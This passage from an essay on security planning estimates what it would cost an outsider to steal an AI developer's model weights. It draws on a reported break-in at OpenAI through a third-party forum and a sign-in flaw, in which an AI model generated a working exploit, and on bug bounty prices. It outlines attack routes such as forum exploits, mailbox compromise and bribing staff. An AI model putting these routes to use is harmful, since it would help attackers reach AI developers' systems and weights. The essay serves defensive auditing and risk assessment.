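The break-in was at best partly authorised, though people often describe it as authorised research. The researchers reported the flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, but in a comment they published with their account, OpenAI said that testing the forum was "explicitly excluded from our bug bounty program". The reward was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, and OpenAI said it did not cover the researchers' actions against Discourse. OpenAI had therefore not authorised their first step. According to the timeline, they then entered the employees' accounts several hours after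 sending their first report, to demonstrate how serious the problem was. OpenAI's later payment doesn't show that it would have agreed to that step in advance.

Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, reports that the team spent less than $3,000 on AI models. Three people working for three days at Ablon and Bogart's rate would add about $7,200 in wages, bringing the total to roughly $10,000. But the researchers had begun looking for flaws at leading AI companies a few months earlier. If all three worked on this for two months, which is a guess, it would add another $105,000.

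The Chrome chain in the invented developer's browser route costs $500,000 to $6 million, which is at least four times and perhaps several hundred times too high compared with this range of $10,000 to $115,000 for reaching an employee's account. The $50,000 to $375,000 for mailboxes is much closer. In this case at least, the price of a substitute was a better estimate of the attacker's cost than the price of the best-known exploit.

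The planner's list of software would also have missed the route. The forum belongs to another company and holds nothing secret, so few people would have listed it as a step between an outsider and the source code. The sign-in service was on the list, but without a price. Neither flaw was the kind of product that brokers advertise. The maker of the forum's faulty component had changed the code the year before, but the fix hadn't reached the version Discourse used. The sign-in flaw was a mistake in how one company had set up its own service. A planner who wants to catch such routes should list every outside service that accepts the company's logins, however unimportant it looks.

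The researchers reached source code, well short of the weights, and didn't try to go further or stay hidden. If the invented developer had the same weakness, an attacker seeking the weights would still need the Linux exploit and have to pay for operations. At the low figures, that route would cost about $102,000, compared with $142,000 for the mailbox route. For a thief who wanted research ideas, the internal repositories might have been enough, and the theft could have cost about $10,000 in money and time.

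The break-in took at most nine days of work and less than $3,000 in purchases. Excluding the months of preparation, that is within RAND's limits for a lone professional. The researchers are specialists, and most lone professionals couldn't have done the same. But the case makes it harder to assume that an attacker needs the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 category to get inside a leading AI company.

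The $6,500 reward is a poor measure of the route's cost or value. It covered only one of the two flaws, OpenAI chose the amount after the work was done, and it didn't pay for the researchers' time. The bounty programme also couldn't have provided a minimum cost for this route. The forum was off limits, so a lack of reports about it would not have shown that it was hard to break into.

OpenAI has since changed how it looks for such flaws. On 2 November, it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test its defences alongside its own staff. It also raised its top bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Four days later, it hired Hacktron, whose team had broken in. Hacktron will check whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside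 services (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*), which is where the July route began.

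## Turning the estimate into a security requirement

Stealing the invented developer's weights would cost an outsider between $142,000 and $2.3 million, excluding wages, according to the route calculation. The company's managers still have to decide whether that is enough and write down their decision so that someone else can check it.

### A bad version and a better one

Nobody could check a requirement such as "It must cost at least $10 million to breach our systems." A breach might mean copying the weights or reading one employee's email, which i-Soon did for as little as $10,000. The attacker might be a stranger or an engineer with access to everything. The requirement also has no date, so nobody can tell which prices apply or when the claim stops being true.

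A better version would be:

> On 31 March 2027, copying the full weights of Model A must cost an outside attacker at least $1 million on average. This amount includes failed attempts but excludes wages. The attacker starts with an ordinary customer account and no exploits, and may buy exploits or stolen passwords, or bribe staff. The security team must be at least 80 percent confident that the cheapest route costs at least this much. It must attach a dated price list that gives the source of each price and records whether anyone paid it. It must revise the estimate at least every three months, and within ten working days of any event on the attached event list.

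The $1 million matches the budget RAND assumes for a criminal group. The company needs separate requirements for an employee who decides alone to steal the weights and for a state that already owns exploits, because neither has to buy much. For the state, it could require its monitoring team to detect nine out of ten practice intrusions within a day.

The confidence level makes it possible to fail the test. Suppose the team is 90 percent confident in a range from L to H, and thinks the true cost is as likely to be half the middle value as double it. If M is the geometric mean of L and H, the chance that the cost exceeds a threshold T is

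1 − Φ(ln(T/M) / σ), where σ = ln(H/L) / 3.29

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate. With a range of $142,000 to $2.3 million, the chance that the cost exceeds $1 million is 25 percent, so the developer doesn't meet the requirement. More precise prices alone wouldn't help if the middle value stayed at about $570,000. Closing the mailbox and bribery routes completely would raise the range to $592,000 to $4.4 million and the chance to 78 percent, just short of the requirement.

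### What should trigger a revision

The attached list should describe events precisely enough for two people to agree on whether one has happened.

If somebody claims a reward for a result that the attacker also needs, the team should lower its cost ceiling for that step. If only the reward amount changes, the team should record the new amount and leave its cost estimate unchanged. Pogorelec reports that in November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, but this didn't make its systems four times harder to attack. The team should record temporary bonuses in a separate column. Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* give the example of a 50 percent bonus that raises a $1,000 reward to $1,500, but only for reports that arrive within set dates. If the team recorded $1,500 as the normal reward, it would later mistake the end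 of the bonus for a price cut.

When a broker leaves the market, the team should find every figure that relies on its offers. The invented developer's high price for a Linux exploit, $500,000, is an old Zerodium offer. If the team replaced it with $250,000, the top of the overall range would fall from $2.3 million to about $1.9 million.

New AI models can make an estimate obsolete overnight. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, describes this happening during Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI. Over several sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't produce an exploit that worked reliably on the forum software as configured. On the evening of 24 July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which produced a working exploit in about three hours. By the next morning, the researchers had adapted it and were inside the forum. Under a quarterly review, the old estimate could have stayed in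 use for months.

A team cannot redo its estimate for every model release, but it could keep a private set of ten recently fixed flaws in the software on its list and have each major new model search the unpatched versions. If a model finds twice as many flaws as its predecessor, or the same number for half the money, the team revises the estimate. These tests are a poor measure of what an attacker would spend, but they are good enough to show that the amount has changed.

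A burst of fixes should also trigger a review of the estimate, though attacker cost could rise or fall. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October. Each fix may make someone's exploit useless, but it also gives attackers a new n-day to use against companies that update slowly.

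The team can raise its cost estimate for a step after a hardening release only once its own machines have the new version. For example, after Discourse fixed the forum flaw, rootxharsh and colleagues warned people who run Discourse on their own servers that updating through the web interface might leave the faulty component in place. Even with the update installed, the estimated total cost of an attack rises only if the hardened software is on the cheapest route.

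### How quickly each figure ages

The intervals below are judgements, and a trigger event overrides any of them.

| Figure | Check it again after | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees for finding a flaw | One month | In Xint's test, the cost for one flaw fell from $43 to $4.24 between July and September 2026 |
| List of services that accept staff logins | One month | Any team in the company can add one |
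| Bounty amounts | Three months | Google cut its basic Chrome reward in spring 2026 and quadrupled it in October |
| Exploit lifespan | Six months | AI is changing how often people rediscover flaws |
| Broker's offer | Six months | Offers can stand for years, but a broker can vanish in a day |
| Paid price, used as a ceiling | One year | It holds only while sellers still offer the same terms |
| Wages | One year | They change slowly compared with the other figures |

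A period without claims on a reward has no fixed interval, because it stops counting as evidence when a clearly better model comes out.

The entry for lifespans may be too generous. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports to other software makers, because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, makers will have 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The change is a policy decision, not a measured collision rate, but Anthropic sees a great many new flaws. That is a good reason to test any estimate that relies on RAND's 6.9-year average with a much shorter lifespan.

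### What the AI developers' bounties cover and pay

An outsider can compare a developer's claim about attack costs with what the developer pays for flaws in its own systems.

| Programme | Highest reward | Known payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, infrastructure and code | Not given in the policy | Not given in the policy |
| OpenAI, security | $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, $100,000 if exceptional, $172,000 with bonuses | $6,500 for the sign-in flaw, September 2026 |
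| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | Not known |
| Google, AI products | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | More than $430,000 in total by October 2025 |
| Google, its own services | $101,010 | Average of $4,175 in late 2024 |
| Google Cloud | $250,000 for full administrative control | Not known |

Under its policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic pays only for the first report of each flaw and requires a working demonstration. The policy states only one amount, $100, for reports that lead to a documentation change and for flaws that another company fixes in coordination with Anthropic. It excludes physical break-ins, insiders, phishing and other social engineering, account takeovers and dependency hijacking (attacks through outside code that a product relies on). It also excludes widely publicised zero-days until a patch has been out for 30 days, although another clause allows case-by-case rewards in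 the first seven days.

OpenAI's maximum bug bounty has risen quickly. Fortune (2023) reported a maximum of $20,000 when the programme opened, with an average payout of $1,287.50 and most rewards between $200 and $300. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. The base reward for an exceptional flaw is still $100,000, and the other $72,000 of the new $172,000 maximum comes from bonuses for good reports and loyal researchers.

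One of the first rewards in 2023 was $6,500, the same amount that Hacktron later received for a flaw that led to OpenAI's internal code. When OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, it promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's was two months old. The same flaw could therefore have earned considerably more a few weeks later.

OpenAI's separate safety programme covers AI misuse and the exposure of company secrets, including information about how its models reason. It pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn of the news site DIGIT.

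Google's AI bug bounty pays a base reward of up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that multipliers can raise this to $30,000 and that past payouts for all AI-related rewards total $430,000. Stealing a model earns up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

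A single panel reviews each report and pays the highest amount that Google's abuse or security table allows, so a server flaw that exposed a model could earn far more than $5,000. The difference in bounties therefore doesn't show that Google's models are four times easier to steal than its users' accounts are to tamper with.

### Testing a claim against the bounty

Neither Anthropic's policy nor Pogorelec's account of OpenAI's new rewards includes an estimate of what an attack would cost. An auditor would have to ask each company for one before making a comparison.

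Suppose a company claims a $10 million attack cost, and its bug bounty program has OpenAI's rewards and Anthropic's exclusions. Even if nobody ever collected the top reward of $172,000, this would support a floor of at most that amount, about 1.7 percent of the claimed cost. The $30,000 reward for an ordinary critical flaw is 0.3 percent of the claimed cost.

The bounty's exclusions weaken the test further. They would rule out mailboxes and bribes, the two cheapest of the invented developer's four routes. The browser route starts by taking over an employee's laptop, and Anthropic's rules forbid attacks on other people's accounts. A researcher could look for the first flaw on the model-serving route, but would have to stop after proving that it existed and could not go on to the weights without breaking the rules.

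These exclusions are sensible, since no company wants strangers to bribe its staff, but they mean that a lack of bounty reports provides no evidence about most routes of attack. Other developers leave similar gaps. OpenAI's programme excluded the help forum that Hacktron broke into, and a March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded some third-party websites that carry Google's brand.

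A developer can fairly reply that a bounty need not equal the loss it prevents. Let D be the loss from a theft, λ the chance that one particular flaw would lead to a theft that wouldn't otherwise happen, and h the cost of handling the report. A bounty b is worth paying if

b + h < λD

If a company's weights are worth $1 billion and fixing a flaw has a one in 20,000 chance of preventing their theft, the fix is worth $50,000. If handling costs $10,000, the company shouldn't pay more than $40,000 for the report, and it can pay less if a smaller bounty is enough to get it. The chance is small because an attacker may never find the flaw, may fail at a later step or may have another way in. Trent mentions one commentator's guess that Hacktron's access could have sold for $100 million, but no buyer is known to have offered that, so the guess isn't evidence that $6,500 was too little.

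The reply is right, but a company that uses it can't also cite the fact that its bounty programme receives few or no reports as evidence that an attack costs $10 million. A low reward is compatible with a high attack cost but is almost no evidence of it.

A company that wants such support could hold a contest. It would put a harmless file in place of the weights on a copy of its systems and offer invited teams $1 million to retrieve it. If the company is 80 percent sure that this can't be done for less than $1 million, it should expect to pay no more than $200,000, plus the cost of running the contest. The invented developer, whose estimate implies a 75 percent chance that the weights can be stolen for less, might have to expect to pay up to $750,000. The contest wouldn't test bribery or the alertness of real staff, so the company would still need to hire testers for those. The contest would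 also have to attract capable teams.

### How these requirements fail

The most common mistake is probably to treat a maximum reward as a cost. Planners drop the words "up to" somewhere between reading the price list and writing the requirement, and the prices in their estimate exactly match the top lines of published lists. A planner who used OpenAI's current maximum of $172,000 for the sign-in flaw would have overstated what the company paid by a factor of 26. Planners can correct this by putting the lowest price anyone has accepted for a comparable result beside each maximum.

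An estimate of $1,437,000 is too precise. Nobody knows the price of a Linux exploit to within a factor of ten, so the last three significant digits come from a spreadsheet rather than from evidence. Two people can check for false precision by making the estimate separately from the same description of the company's systems. If one gets $300,000 and the other $3 million, a stated range of $1.2 million to $1.6 million is far too narrow.

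Companies can also favor software whose exploits happen to have a price when they decide what to secure. Chrome has a broker's price, a bounty and a long history, so a manager can show that a project doubled the cost of attacking it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other systems, is much harder to price. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. The software's makers had released fixes for five flaws that the firm had identified publicly, but many that it had reported privately still had no fix in late November. The firm didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

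An AI developer whose staff connect assistants to internal files through such software may be open to a cheap attack route that its estimate omits. The sign of this failure is a row marked "unknown" with no budget and nobody responsible for it. Managers can guard against it by asking how much each security project raised the cost of the cheapest route, which for the invented developer's Chrome project is zero.

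Adding up the costs of breaching separate defences overstates the attacker's total cost if the same flaw defeats more than one of them. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* describes ways into OpenAI's forum, Slack, Meta's products, GitHub Enterprise and the web framework Next.js through a small group of image-decoding libraries. Suppose a planner counts three such services as separate barriers at $300,000 each, or $900,000 in total. If one flaw affects all three and adapting the exploit costs $50,000 for each additional service, the attacker pays $400,000.

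Monitoring can fail in the same way. According to Trent, Hacktron says that only Shopify noticed, out of all the targets in its image-library campaign. A planner who assumes that each company or department has an independent chance of raising the alarm will overestimate the chance that any of them does. A sign of this mistake is a written estimate that adds up the costs of the steps without recording which ones share a library, a supplier or a security team.

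### A checklist for an outside auditor

1. Write down an observation that would prove the requirement false. If there isn't one, send the requirement back.
2. Trace the three most influential prices to their original sources. Check the date, the exact product and whether anyone paid.
3. Halve and double each of those prices, and see whether the company still passes or fails.
4. Ask who is responsible for each item without a price, and what they have done about it since the last audit.
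5. Ask which single flaw, account or supplier would remove the most steps from a route.
6. Compare the exclusions in the company's bounty programme with its cheapest routes, and ask who tests the excluded ones.
7. Pick two recent trigger events, such as a major model release and a changed reward, and check that the team revised its estimate on time.
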